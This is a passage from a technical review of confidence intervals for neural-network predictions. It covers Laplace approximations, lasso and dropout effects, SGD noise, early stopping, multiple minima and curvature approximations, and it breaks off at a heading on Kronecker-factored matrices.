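The new intervals cover the truth far more often than the bootstrap ones, but they are two to seven times as wide. Since the bound should hold at all test inputs at once, coverage of 80% or 90% falls well short. Bias is the most likely cause, although the constants assumed for the tails may contribute. The comparison also puts the bootstrap at a disadvantage, because ten refits cannot give a 99% interval. Even if they came from exactly the right distribution, an eleventh would fall within their range only 9/11 of the time, or 82%.

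In another experiment, with a single input, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori removed all training points between −0.5 and 0.5. The new intervals were wide inside this gap, but the bootstrap intervals were not. The researchers also removed the points in the corresponding box in the larger experiments, but with ten independent normal inputs only about 7 in 100,000 points fall inside it. The table therefore gives little information about how the intervals behave in gaps in the data.

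The intervals may also fail to widen in a gap in the training data. The sampling variance in a single direction is largest at h = λ and falls to zero in a flat direction. The intervals therefore widen away from the data only if the prediction there depends on directions that the data determine weakly, but not too weakly relative to λ.

### The linearised Laplace method

The Laplace approximation gives a distribution over the weights, which an analyst can convert into predictions in two ways. One is to draw weight vectors from it and run the network with each. The other, the *linearised* Laplace method, replaces the network with its linear approximation at θ̂, so the prediction has variance

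g(x)ᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹g(x)/n

This is the delta method with the Bayesian covariance. David MacKay developed the Bayesian treatment of networks behind it in the early 1990s.

The two-weight network shows why linearising can help. Suppose that f(x) = abx has noise variance 1 and E[x²] = 1, that n = 10,000 and λ = 0.0001, and that training ended at a = b = 1. The data determine the slope ab to within about 0.01. But if H is computed as the average of g gᵀ, only the prior limits the weights along the flat direction (1, −1), so the Laplace approximation has a standard deviation of 1/√(nλ) = 1 there. Moving a distance u in this direction changes the slope from 1 to 1 − u²/2, so weights sampled from the approximation give slopes that are too small by 0.5 on average, or fifty standard errors. This error arises because the exact posterior follows the curve ab = 1, while the normal approximation follows its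 tangent. Linearising the network in its weights removes the error, because moving along the tangent then leaves the prediction unchanged.

The Laplace expansion assumes that θ̂ minimises the penalised loss. If training stops where the penalised gradient is r instead of zero, the quadratic approximation has its minimum at θ̂ − (H + λI)⁻¹r. In the direction with h = λ = 0.01, a remaining gradient of 0.002 puts the centre of the approximate posterior 0.1 away from the trained weight, which is more than the Bayesian standard error of 0.071. Early stopping and the optimiser AdamW are common causes of a remaining gradient. AdamW applies weight decay separately from the rescaled loss gradient, so the point where it settles need not minimise L(θ) + (λ/2)|θ|².

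Normalisation layers cause a more basic problem. They rescale their inputs to a standard size, so multiplying the weights that feed them by a constant leaves the function unchanged. Shrinking those weights then always lowers the penalised loss, which has no minimum as long as they are nonzero. Antorán and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting the linearised Laplace model evidence for modern deep learning*, showed that this matters most when the analyst also uses the approximation to choose λ. The λ with the highest marginal likelihood satisfies

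nλ|θ̂|² = Σⱼ hⱼ/(hⱼ + λ)

so weights of the wrong size lead to the wrong λ, and the width of every error bar depends on λ. They recommend finding the minimum of the linearised model's own penalised loss and using those weights in the equation.

Away from a minimum, H + λI may also have negative eigenvalues, which would imply negative variances. Nilsen and colleagues report that the exact Hessian of a trained classifier is rarely positive definite and that its negative eigenvalues vary widely between initialisations. They replaced the lower end of the spectrum with positive values, and the resulting uncertainties were perfectly correlated with those from G + λI. For squared error, a common alternative is to keep only the average of g gᵀ, which has no negative eigenvalues.

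### Penalties that set weights to zero

The *lasso* uses the penalty λΣⱼ|θⱼ| instead of the sum of squares, and it sets some estimates exactly to zero. In a regression with one coefficient, E[x²] = 1 and noise variance 1, the lasso moves the least-squares estimate towards zero by λ, stopping if it reaches zero. With a true coefficient of zero and λ = 1/√n, the lasso estimate is exactly zero in 68% of samples at every n, so a normal distribution cannot describe it.

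Knight and Fu derived the limiting distributions of lasso estimates for any fixed number of coefficients. In one example, two predictors have a correlation of 0.97 and the second has no effect. At a moderate penalty, the second estimate is exactly zero with probability 0.53. The first has a limiting variance of 5.8σ², compared with 16σ² without the penalty, but a bias of −1.9σ. Its root-mean-square error, scaled by √n, still falls from 4σ to 3.1σ. The lasso improves the estimate but makes its standard error hard to interpret. An early approximation gave a standard error of zero whenever the estimate was zero, which Knight and Fu call "clearly unsatisfactory". Potscher and Leeb (2009) studied the distributions of the lasso and related estimators in finite samples and in the limit.

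Ordinary weight decay can act like a lasso penalty in neural networks. In f(x) = abx, the smallest value of (λ/2)(a² + b²) for a given slope s = ab is λ|s|, so weight decay on the two weights is a lasso penalty on the slope. With n = 10,000 and λ = 0.01, a true slope of zero gives a fitted slope of exactly zero in 68% of training sets. Both weights are then zero, so the prediction gradient and the delta variance are also zero. If the true slope is 0.005, this happens in 62% of training sets, and the interval has zero width around the wrong value. When the fitted slope is not zero, the penalised sandwich gives a standard error of 0.01, but the penalty pulls the estimate toward zero by λ = 0.01. For a true slope of 0.05, the nominal 95% interval then covers the true slope 83% of the time.

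The same calculation applies to a hidden ReLU unit with output weight a and input weights w, because multiplying w by a positive constant and dividing a by it leaves the function unchanged. At a minimum, |a| equals the length of w, so the weight decay penalty is λ|a||w|, which can set whole units to zero. This is useful when the network has more units than the true function requires, but any prediction that depends on a unit near the threshold has no normal limit.

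### Dropout

Dropout switches off each unit at random during training, keeping it with probability q and dividing its output by q to compensate. For a linear model with squared error, averaging the loss over the random switches gives

½(y − Σⱼθⱼxⱼ)² + ((1 − q)/(2q)) Σⱼθⱼ²xⱼ²

In linear regression, dropout is a form of weight decay in which λ for weight j is (1 − q)/q times the average of xⱼ², where q is the probability of keeping an input. In a model with one weight and q = 0.9, the weight shrinks to 90% of its least-squares value, and more data do not reduce this bias. The estimate still minimises an average of independent losses, so the sandwich formula applies if each example's loss is averaged over the dropout switches.

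Many analysts leave dropout on after training and use the spread of the predictions as an error bar. Nilsen and colleagues note that a theory casting this as approximate Bayesian inference made it popular, and that others have questioned which kind of uncertainty it measures. In the linear model, the spread across switches has variance

((1 − q)/q) Σⱼθ̂ⱼ²xⱼ²

which contains neither n nor the noise variance. For a single input and q = 0.9, the standard deviation is a third of the prediction, whether the model saw a hundred examples or a million. With 1,000 inputs that contribute equally, it is about 1% of the prediction. In hidden layers, training can change the weights to make the network less sensitive to the switches, so the spread may depend on the data indirectly, but nothing forces it to match the data variance. This may help to explain why dropout coverage varied so widely in the experiments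 of Huang and colleagues.

### Data augmentation

Image classifiers often train on altered copies of each picture, such as shifted or mirrored ones, with the label unchanged. Counting m copies of each of n pictures as nm independent examples makes the standard errors too small. When the copies are nearly identical, H and G hardly change, but the formula divides by nm instead of n. With ten copies, the standard error shrinks by a factor of √10 ≈ 3.2, and a nominal 95% interval covers only about 46% of the time. If training draws a fresh alteration at every pass, m has no natural limit, so this way of counting would push the standard error towards zero.

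The sandwich formula is correct if each original picture counts as one example. Then sᵢ is the average loss gradient over all copies of picture i, G is computed from these n averages, and the sandwich is divided by n. If the gradients of two copies have correlation ρ, the naive variance, which treats the m copies of each picture as independent examples, is too small by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. This factor is 8.2 for ten copies and ρ = 0.8. The correlation tends to be high because all copies share the same label and therefore any error in it.

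Augmentation can still reduce the true variance. With ρ = 0.8, averaging over ten copies lowers the variance of an example's gradient by 18%, and the copies may also add curvature in directions where the loss on the original pictures is flat. However, augmentation introduces bias if an alteration changes the correct answer, as turning a handwritten 6 upside down does. The Bayesian variance (H + λI)⁻¹/n requires the same care with n, but it has no matrix G to account for the dependence between copies.

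## Stochastic training, early stopping and several minima

The limit theorems for penalised and unpenalised estimates describe an exact minimum of the training loss, but training usually ends elsewhere because the optimiser uses noisy gradients and stops after a fixed amount of training. A different random seed, which changes the initial weights and the order of the data, may also lead to a different minimum. Gradient noise adds variance that the delta method omits, and early stopping adds bias. If there are several minima, a prediction can follow a mixture of distributions that no formula evaluated at one set of weights can describe.

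### Noise at a constant step size

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a batch of B training examples, computes their average loss gradient and moves the weights against it by that gradient times η, the step size or learning rate. Consider one direction in which the training loss has constant curvature h. Let uₖ be the distance from the minimum after k steps, and let s² be the variance of a single example's gradient in that direction. Then

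uₖ = (1 − ηh)uₖ₋₁ − ηεₖ

where the batch noise εₖ has variance s²/B. The variance V of uₖ settles at the value that one more step leaves unchanged:

V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²s²/B, so V = ηs²/(Bh(2 − ηh)) ≈ ηs²/(2Bh)

The approximation holds when ηh is small. The sandwich formula gives a data variance of s²/(nh²) in the same direction. Dividing one by the other cancels s²:

V / data variance ≈ ηhn/(2B)

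With η = 0.1, B = 100 and n = 50,000, the ratio of optimiser-noise variance to delta variance is 2.5 at h = 0.1 and 0.025 at h = 0.001. Optimiser noise therefore matters in steep directions, which the data determine well, and hardly at all in flat ones. At h = 0.1 the total variance is 3.5 times the delta variance, so a nominal 95% interval that omits the noise covers its target about 70% of the time.

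Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, derived the same result for all directions at once. The stationary covariance Σ of the weights solves

ΣH + HΣ = (η/B)G

If the model is correct and G equals H, the solution is Σ = (η/(2B))I, where I is the identity matrix. The noise then has the same variance in every direction and adds η|g(x)|²/(2B) to the variance of a prediction. The derivation assumes that the gradient noise is normal, its covariance is constant near the minimum, the steps are small enough for a continuous-time approximation, and the loss is quadratic with a positive definite Hessian. An over-parameterised network violates the last assumption unless weight decay makes the Hessian positive definite, in which case h + λ replaces h in the ratio above.

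The failure is often harmless. If moving the weights in some direction changes no training prediction, every example's gradient is zero in that direction, so SGD adds no noise there and the weights keep their initial position along it. If a network trained on squared error fits every outcome exactly, all the gradients vanish and the noise stops, so the seed affects the result only through the path that training took.

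Mandt and colleagues also proposed using the noise for approximate Bayesian inference, by choosing η so that the stationary distribution resembles the posterior. With G equal to H and a negligible penalty, the two variances agree in a direction of curvature h when η = 2B/(nh). For the values above, this step size is 0.04 at h = 0.1 and 4 at h = 0.001, but a step size of 4 makes training diverge in every direction with h above 0.5. No single step size can match the posterior in a network with a wide range of curvatures, so a good match needs a matrix that rescales the step in each direction. Momentum does not help, because it changes the size of the covariance but not its shape.

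The stationary formula also assumes that the noise has had time to build up, which takes about 1/(ηh) steps. This is 100 steps at h = 0.1 and 10,000 steps, or 20 passes over the data, at h = 0.001. Most software shuffles the data before each pass and uses every example once, so the noise terms nearly cancel over a pass. The true noise is therefore smaller than the formula implies in directions that need many passes to settle.

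### Averaging the iterates

Averaging the weights over many steps removes most of the noise. Summing the recursion over K steps and solving for the average distance ū gives, in matrix form,

ū = −H⁻¹ε̄ − H⁻¹(u_K − u₀)/(ηK)

The first term contains the average noise ε̄, whose covariance is G/(BK), so the term has covariance H⁻¹GH⁻¹/(BK), whatever the step size. If training uses each of n fresh examples once, then BK = n and the average iterate has exactly the sandwich covariance around θ*. If training draws batches at random from a fixed training set for the equivalent of E passes, the average iterate varies around θ̂ with 1/E of the sandwich covariance, so ten passes add 10% to the variance due to the data.

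The last term is the remaining effect of the starting point, and it vanishes only if ηK is large enough. Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky proved in 1992 that the argument also holds when the loss is not quadratic, provided that it is strongly convex (its curvature stays above some positive constant everywhere) and the steps shrink at a suitable rate. Typically, the size of step k is proportional to k^(−ρ), with ρ between 1/2 and 1.

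The final iterate is harder to use. Blanchet, Glynn and Yang (2026) explain in *Statistical Inference for Stochastic Gradient Descent* that it reaches the 1/√n rate only with step size c/k at step k, where c exceeds 1/(2h) and h is the smallest curvature. If h is 0.0001, c must exceed 5,000, and in a direction with curvature 1 the first 2,500 steps would overshoot so far that they increase the error.

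Both results assume that the gradient noise has a finite variance, but some researchers have measured much heavier tails when training deep networks. Blanchet and colleagues study gradients whose tail probabilities fall like r^(−α), with α between 1 and 2. Apart from slowly varying factors, the error of the average then shrinks like n^(−(1 − 1/α)), or n^(−1/3) for α = 1.5, and the rescaled error converges to a heavy-tailed stable distribution. To build confidence regions, they divide the error by a scale computed from the same training run, which cancels the unknown rate. They then estimate the quantiles of this ratio from short auxiliary runs. Their theory still requires a strongly convex loss.

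Gradients from a finite training set have finite variance at any fixed θ, but a large step size can still make the weights heavy-tailed. In a regression with one standard normal input, full-batch gradient descent is stable for any step size below 2. SGD with one fresh example per step has a stationary distribution with finite variance only for step sizes below 2/3, according to a formula in *Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026).

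### The bias of a constant step

Many practitioners keep the step size constant for long stretches of training. Averaging then removes the variance but leaves a bias, because the noise interacts with any asymmetry of the loss. Suppose that the gradient at distance u from the minimum is hu + cu²/2. In the stationary state the average gradient is zero, so the average distance is

E[u] = −cV/(2h) ≈ −cηs²/(4Bh²)

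The iterates spend more time on the side where the loss rises more slowly. This bias is proportional to η and does not shrink with more steps. For linear regression, c is zero and the bias disappears.

Keslin and Wu (2026), in *Strong Gaussian Approximation of Constant Learning Rate SGD*, compared this bias with the effect of the starting point when training takes n steps, each using one fresh example. In units of 1/√n, the bias is of order η√n and the effect of the starting point is of order 1/(η√n). The product of these orders is 1, so no step size makes both negligible. At n = 10,000 and η = 0.01, both are of order 1, and halving η halves the bias but doubles the effect of the starting point.

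They prove that two remedies recover the sandwich covariance around the true optimum. One is to discard the early iterates, which allows a step size smaller than 1/√n. The other is Richardson–Romberg extrapolation, which takes two runs with step sizes η and 2η, from the same start and on the same data, and reports twice the first run's average minus the second's. This cancels the bias proportional to η, so the step can be large enough for the effect of the starting point to vanish. If the two runs used independent data instead, the covariance would be 2² + 1² = 5 times as large.

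Li and colleagues keep η fixed while n grows. They prove that the average is asymptotically normal around the mean of the stationary distribution, from any starting point, and they expand the gap between that mean and the optimum in powers of η. Combining runs with three step sizes cancels the terms in η and η². They also estimate the covariance during training, without storing the iterates. Their nominal 95% intervals need a great deal of data. For linear regression with a base step of 0.025, coverage over 500 runs was as follows:

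| n | Coverage, basic variance estimate | Coverage, bias-reduced variance estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 28% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 84% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 91% | 95% |

The logistic regression in the same experiments needed a million examples to reach 90% and 91% coverage. Linear regression has no step-size bias, so its low coverage at small n must come mainly from the starting point or from a variance estimate that is too small. These simulations used normal noise, for which ordinary least squares gives exact intervals from far fewer examples.

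Keslin and Wu, and Li and colleagues, assume strong convexity. Zhang, Mao and Mukherjee (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima*, relax this to convex losses whose minimum is flatter than quadratic. If the loss rises like |u|ᵐ near the minimum, the iterates spread over a distance of order η^(1/m). For a step size of η = 0.0001, this is 0.01 in the quadratic case and 0.1 for m = 4. The limiting distribution is generally not normal when m exceeds 2. For a one-dimensional loss u⁴/4 and noise variance s², the rescaled density is proportional to exp(−y⁴/(2s²)), with a flatter top and thinner tails than a normal density.

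Singular networks have minima of this kind, but the theorem does not cover them. For example, if f(x) = abx and the true slope is zero, the loss is proportional to (ab)², which grows as the fourth power of a along the line a = b. This loss is not convex, and the gradient noise vanishes at a = b = 0, whereas the theorem requires noise at the minimum.

### Stopping before convergence

Now leave the noise aside and suppose that gradient descent takes tiny steps on the full training loss. Let t be the training time, meaning the step size times the number of steps. In a direction with curvature h, the distance to the minimum shrinks by the factor exp(−ht), so

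θ(t) = (1 − exp(−ht))θ̂ + exp(−ht)θ₀

where θ₀ is the initial weight. Only the fraction 1 − exp(−ht) of the fit is complete. The bias and the sampling variance follow directly:

- bias: −exp(−ht)(θ* − θ₀)
- variance: (1 − exp(−ht))² s²/(nh²)

Weight decay that pulls towards θ₀ has the same form, with h/(h + λ) as the completed fraction. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compare the two at λ = 1/t. They show that the early-stopped estimate is exactly a penalised estimate, but with a penalty that depends on the curvature:

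λ(h) = h/(exp(ht) − 1)

This penalty is close to 1/t in flat directions and almost zero in steep ones. With a step size of 0.1 and 100 passes of 500 steps, t is 5,000, so the penalty is 0.0002 in the flattest directions and 0.000007 at h = 0.001. An analyst could replace the constant λ in the penalised sandwich formula with λ(h), at least for a model that is linear in its weights.

Ali and colleagues also prove that, at λ = 1/t, the mean squared error of the early-stopped estimate is at most 1.69 times that of weight decay. The remaining bias exp(−ht) is always at most the weight-decay bias 1/(1 + ht). The standard error is at most 1.2985 times that of weight decay, so the variance is at most 1.2985², or about 1.69, times as large. The bound holds for any fixed set of inputs, including when p > n. For predictions at new inputs, they prove it only on average over true coefficients. If each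 method uses its best tuning, the ratio of average errors lies between 1 and 1.22.

Methods with similar mean squared errors can have different coverage. The table below uses t = 5,000, λ = 0.0002, n = 50,000 and G = H, and assumes that the true weight lies 0.5 from its initial value. Each nominal 95% interval uses the correct sampling variance for its method.

| Curvature h | Bias, early stopping | Standard error | Coverage | Bias, weight decay | Standard error | Coverage |
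|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.140 | 95% | 0.083 | 0.118 | 89% |
| 0.0001 | 0.303 | 0.176 | 59% | 0.333 | 0.149 | 39% |
| 0.00001 | 0.476 | 0.069 | 0% | 0.476 | 0.067 | 0% |

Early stopping does better in the first two rows because its bias shrinks exponentially once ht exceeds 1. In the last row training has barely begun, so both estimates stay near the initial weight, and both standard errors are small because the data have barely moved it. The unpenalised formula 1/√(nh) gives standard errors of 0.45 and 1.41 in the last two rows. These are far larger than the sampling variation of the early-stopped weights, but the resulting intervals contain the true value.

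A small gradient is poor evidence that training has converged. In the second row, the expected gradient when training stops is 0.0001 × 0.303, or about 0.00003, which would pass most convergence checks. But the classical proof requires the remaining gradient to be much smaller than the random error of the average gradient in this direction, which is only 0.000045.

Li and Giessing (2026), in *Statistical Inference on Gradient Flows*, avoid the comparison with θ̂ altogether. They consider the path that gradient descent would follow on the *expected* loss from the same starting point, and split the error at time t into two parts:

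- the distance between the path on the training data and this ideal path, which is random and of order 1/√n;
- the distance between the ideal path and θ*, which is fixed and is the bias of stopping at t.

They prove that the random part is asymptotically normal uniformly over all t, and they compute its covariance during training, without matrix inversion or retraining. Uniformity matters because analysts usually stop when the loss on held-out data starts to rise, which makes t depend on the data. At a finite t, the interval is for the ideal path. It becomes an interval for θ* only if training continues long enough for the bias to vanish.

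One of their bounds shows why this is difficult for networks. Without convexity, the gap between the two paths can grow by a factor of up to t·exp(at), where −a is the lowest curvature of the training loss. For a = 0.01 and t = 5,000, the exponential alone is e⁵⁰. The gap in a real network is presumably much smaller, but the bound is too loose to guarantee that.

*Gradient descent inference in empirical risk minimization* (2024) corrects the bias directly by adding a term computed during training to the gradient-descent iterates, then constructs confidence intervals from them. In a linear model the corrected iterate needs no further adjustment for bias, whatever the loss and penalty, but in a generalised logistic model the analyst must also estimate a bias factor numerically. These intervals are for the models' coefficients, not for the predictions of a deep network.

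In a network, the curvatures change during training, and the initial weight θ₀ is random. The term exp(−ht)θ₀ therefore differs between seeds, so part of the apparent bias for one seed appears as training variance across many seeds.

### Several minima

A strongly convex loss has a single minimum, so theorems that assume strong convexity don't cover training that could end in different places. *An Analysis of Constant Step Size SGD in the Non-convex Regime* (Yu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes that the loss rises at least quadratically far from the origin, and lets it have any shape nearby. If the gradient also grows at most linearly and the noise can push the weights in any direction, constant-step SGD has a unique stationary distribution, and averages of the weights over a long run are asymptotically normal around its mean. The bias between that mean and any particular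 minimum is bounded, but a smaller step size does not shrink it unless the loss meets further conditions near its minima.

One of their examples, the function x² + 10 sin x, has minima near −1.3 and 3.8. With η = 0.01 and gradient noise of variance 25, a standard estimate of the time that SGD needs to escape from the higher minimum exceeds 10¹⁶ steps. The normal limit holds only for runs much longer than that. Any run of realistic length stays in the basin where it started (the region from which descent leads to the same minimum). An analyst who computed a standard error from its iterates would get a small, stable number, but it would measure only the spread around that one minimum. Networks also violate the condition on the gradient. In the two-weight model f(x) = abx with squared error, the gradient grows like the cube of the weights.

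Different minima are harmless if they are reordered or rescaled copies of one another, since every copy makes the same predictions. Minima that correspond to different functions add variance to the predictions. Suppose that at some input the networks in one basin predict 0.60 on average and those in another predict 0.70, that each basin attracts half of all seeds, and that the data variance within a basin gives a standard error of 0.02. Over training sets and seeds together, the prediction has a standard deviation of √(0.02² + 0.05²) = 0.054 and a distribution with two peaks. The delta method gives 0.02, because it uses H, G and g(x) at one minimum, which contain no information about the other.

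The variance of a prediction still splits into a data part and a training part, as in Huang and colleagues. This split is the law of total variance, so it holds for any network and does not depend on their theory of wide networks. The two parts need not be independent, however. A few more training examples may change the share of seeds that end in each basin, or remove a basin entirely, so the seed-averaged prediction can vary with the training set by more than a within-basin formula implies.

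Test accuracy is a poor measure of this variation, because it can be identical for every seed while individual predictions change. Two classifiers that are each right on 95% of the test inputs may disagree on as many as 10% of them. Squared error is more informative, because averaging the predictions of two seeds halves the training variance and leaves the rest of the error unchanged. For example, if the average had a 40% lower expected error than a single network, the training variance would account for 80% of the single network's error.

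### What an interval should cover

If training finds an exact, unique minimum and the model is correct, the network converges to the true function as the data grow, so the true function is the natural target for a confidence interval. When these conditions fail, the interval needs a stated target. Huang and colleagues distinguish three candidates: the average over seeds for the given training set, the limit of that average as n grows, and the best possible predictor. The difference between the last two is approximation error, which neither more seeds nor more data can remove.

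Another target is the function that this network would reach with unlimited data if training stayed in the same basin. The local delta method gives an interval for this target. In the example with two basins, suppose that the true value at the input is 0.68. The table compares a delta interval from one randomly seeded network, ±0.039, with an interval from an ensemble of ten seeds. The ensemble's standard error is √(0.02² + 0.05²/10) = 0.025, assuming that the data error is the same in both basins.

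| Target | Value | Coverage, one network | Coverage, ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of this network's basin | 0.60 or 0.70 | 95% | – |
| Average over seeds | 0.65 | 29% | 95% |
| True function | 0.68 | 43% | 78% |

The delta interval is valid, but for a narrower question than most users have. It suits an engineer who has already deployed a particular network and wants to know how much its prediction at x would change with more data from the same source. Even this quantity can be ill defined, because a basin in the training loss may have no counterpart in the expected loss. The basin then disappears as data are added, and the network's limit depends on where training goes next.

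To learn whether a result depends on the training recipe or on one lucky run, a researcher would naturally estimate the average over seeds. This requires training several networks or using a method that removes the effect of the initial weights, and such a method has so far been proved to work only for very wide networks.

A doctor who uses a predicted risk wants to know the patient's true risk. Retraining cannot measure how far the seed average is from the truth, because every run shares the same architecture, penalty and stopping rule, and therefore much of the same bias. In the example, training unlimited seeds reduces the standard error to 0.02 but lowers coverage of the true value from 78% to 68%. A valid interval for the true value needs either a bound on the bias, which requires assumptions about how smooth the true function is, or a correction estimated from the residuals, which is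 available for averages over many inputs but not in general for a single prediction.

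## Computing the delta variance for a large network

Even an interval for the narrowest target, the limit of one network's own basin, requires the covariance matrix Σ. Computing Σ with the penalised formulas means inverting H + λI, which has p² entries. For a network with 11 million weights, these entries would take up about 240 terabytes in single precision, even with each symmetric pair stored only once. Practical methods replace the matrix with something much smaller, which can change the standard error by a large factor.

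The product of H and a vector v is the rate at which the loss gradient changes as the weights move along v. A technique that Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994 computes Hv exactly with two passes of backpropagation, without forming H. An iterative solver can use these products to find (H + λI)⁻¹g(x), but each iteration passes over the training data, and every new input needs its own solution. The kernel formula for very wide networks inverts a matrix with one row per training output. With 50,000 images in ten classes, that matrix has 500,000 rows and takes half a terabyte to store. Most methods therefore summarise the curvature once, after training, and reuse the summary for every prediction.

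### Which matrix to approximate

For one training example, let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the network's outputs fₖ, and let D be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. The chain rule gives

Hessian of the example's loss = JᵀDJ + Σₖ (∂loss/∂fₖ) ∇²fₖ

The first term, averaged over the examples, is the *generalised Gauss–Newton matrix*. It has no negative eigenvalues, because squared error and cross-entropy are convex in the outputs. For both losses, D does not depend on the observed outcome, and the matrix equals the Fisher information at θ̂, averaged over the training inputs. For squared error, this equality requires dividing the loss by σ². The matrix G uses the observed outcomes and is often called the *empirical Fisher*.

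These matrices agree in large samples from a correct model, but they can differ greatly in an overfitted network. If training on the 100 patients who all survived stops at a survival probability of 0.99, the standard error of the log-odds is about 10 using G⁻¹/n, 1 using H⁻¹/n and 0.1 using the sandwich.

The choice also matters when some labels are noisier than others. In *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, Nodet and George (2026) trained two-class networks on pictures of clothing after giving one type of garment random labels. For each test picture, they computed one variance from a formula that assumes constant noise and another from a sandwich. They then scored how well each variance, and the ratio of the two, singled out the mislabelled type, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. The constant-noise variance scored 0.67, the sandwich 0.80,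 and the ratio of the sandwich to the constant-noise variance 0.99. For a type of garment removed from the training data, the constant-noise variance and the sandwich scored about the same, at 0.69 and 0.68.

Their sandwich also corrects for overfitting by dividing each training residual by one minus the example's *leverage*, the amount by which the fitted value at xᵢ moves when the outcome yᵢ moves by one. In a linear model, this gives exactly the error at xᵢ after refitting without example i. If λ is small and the fit nearly perfect, the residual and one minus the leverage both shrink in proportion to λ, so their ratio stays finite. The corrected sandwich therefore does not collapse to zero as the ordinary one does, if the leverages are accurate.

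### Eigenvalues of random and trained networks

Researchers had known for decades that most curvature eigenvalues of a network are close to zero. *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2018) derived this pattern for wide networks with random weights. If each hidden layer has about M units, the network has of order M² weights. The average eigenvalue of the Fisher information is then of order 1/M, and the largest is of order M. The sum of the eigenvalues is also of order M, so the largest one's share of the total does not shrink as the network widens, and at most of order M of the roughly M² eigenvalues can exceed any fixed positive threshold.

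That theory describes a network before training. For trained networks, Nilsen and colleagues computed the 1,500 largest and 1,500 smallest eigenvalues of 16 classifiers of handwritten digits that differed only in their initial weights. The largest were nearly the same in all 16, but the unstable negative eigenvalues of H persisted after λ was added. The roughly 90,000 eigenvalues in between were all close to zero.

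Whether the negative eigenvalues can safely be discarded depends on their cause. Granziol and colleagues suggested in 2019 that they are a finite-sample effect, since they move towards zero if n grows while the weights stay fixed. They could also arise because training stopped at a point that is not a minimum. The classical theorem does not apply at such a point, and replacing the eigenvalues makes the variance positive without making it correct.

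### Keeping the largest eigenvalues

Nilsen and colleagues use the flat part of the spectrum to avoid most of the computation. Their method, written here for H, works as follows:

1. Compute the K largest eigenvalues h₁, …, h_K of H and their eigenvectors q₁, …, q_K with the Lanczos algorithm, which needs only products Hv.
2. Assume that every other eigenvalue of H lies between 0 and h_K. The corresponding eigenvalues of (H + λI)⁻¹ then lie between 1/(h_K + λ) and 1/λ. Replace them all with the midpoint m of this range.
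3. For a new input x, compute the components cₖ = qₖᵀg(x) and the squared length of what remains, r² = |g(x)|² − Σₖcₖ².
4. Report the variance (1/n)[Σₖ cₖ²/(hₖ + λ) + m r²].

The other eigenvectors are not needed, because the formula uses only the total length r² of the gradient along them. The error is at most

(r²/(2n)) × [1/λ − 1/(h_K + λ)]

which is zero if h_K is zero. The bound relies on the assumption in step 2, so it does not cover negative eigenvalues of H. For G, the method finds the eigenvectors from the gradients of single examples, which it processes in batches. The computing time grows in proportion to p, and so does the memory.

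The method was tested on two small convolutional networks with λ = 0.01. One had 93,322 weights and classified handwritten digits (MNIST), with K = 1,500. The other had 122,570 weights and classified small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), with K = 2,500. For the larger network, the eigenvectors take 1.2 gigabytes, compared with 30 gigabytes for the full matrix.

This λ is much larger than the 0.0005 that is common for image classifiers, and the CIFAR-10 network classified only 70% of its training images correctly. A larger penalty makes the approximation more accurate. If h_K = 0.002, the inverse eigenvalues lie between 83 and 100 at λ = 0.01, so the midpoint is off by at most 9%. At λ = 0.0005 they lie between 400 and 2,000, and the midpoint could be off by as much as 67%.

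Standard errors based on H, G and the sandwich had squared correlations of at least 0.995 across the test images. The sandwich had λI in its middle matrix, which brings it closer to the other two. On MNIST, however, the standard errors from G were 22% larger than those from H, and those from the sandwich were 25% smaller than those from G. If the values from G were correct, a nominal 95% interval from the sandwich would have 86% coverage. On CIFAR-10, the gaps were at most 7%.

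For images like the training data, the top K directions account for nearly all the variance, even though the formula gives the other directions the largest weights. In a regression where H is the average of g gᵀ, this is because the average of cₖ² over the training inputs is hₖ. Direction k therefore contributes hₖ/(hₖ + λ) on average, which is close to zero when hₖ is much smaller than λ.

This relation need not hold for an unfamiliar image. Nilsen and colleagues computed the uncertainty of one image unlike any MNIST digit while raising K to 1,500. The full formula's estimate levelled off at about K = 600, above the values for the ten most uncertain training images. A low-rank version that drops the term m r² gave an estimate that was still rising at K = 1,500 and remained below the full one. It understates the uncertainty because, like the pseudo-inverse, it assigns no variance to undetermined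 directions. Restoring the term makes the result depend on λ, as the Bayesian variance always does in flat directions.

Misclassified images had larger standard errors on average than correctly classified ones. But these are standard errors of class probabilities, whose gradients shrink with P(1 − P), so a confident wrong prediction can have a small standard error whichever covariance matrix is used.

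### Diagonal matrices

Storing K eigenvectors becomes expensive in larger networks. With 11 million weights and K = 2,500, they take 110 gigabytes. The cheapest alternative keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, which needs one number per weight:

diagonal variance = (1/n) Σⱼ gⱼ(x)²/(Hⱼⱼ + λ)

The diagonal approximation ignores all correlations between the errors of different weights. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, where the errors of a and b largely cancel, the diagonal formula without a penalty gives exactly twice the correct variance.

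The diagonal approximation overstates the variance far more in an over-parameterised network. For a regression with one output and a negligible penalty, the diagonal variance averages pσ²/n over the training inputs, since each of the p weights contributes σ²/n. The full matrix gives at most σ², because its rank is at most n. With 11 million weights and 50,000 examples, the diagonal standard error is therefore at least about 15 times too large on the training inputs.

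The diagonal formula can give a variance that is much too small for unfamiliar inputs. Take a linear regression on two features with variance 1 and correlation 0.99. At the query (1, 1), which resembles the training data, the correct variance is 1.0σ²/n and the diagonal formula gives 2σ²/n. At (1, −1), where the features have opposite signs, the correct variance is 200σ²/n, but the diagonal formula still gives 2σ²/n.

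### Kronecker-factored matrices

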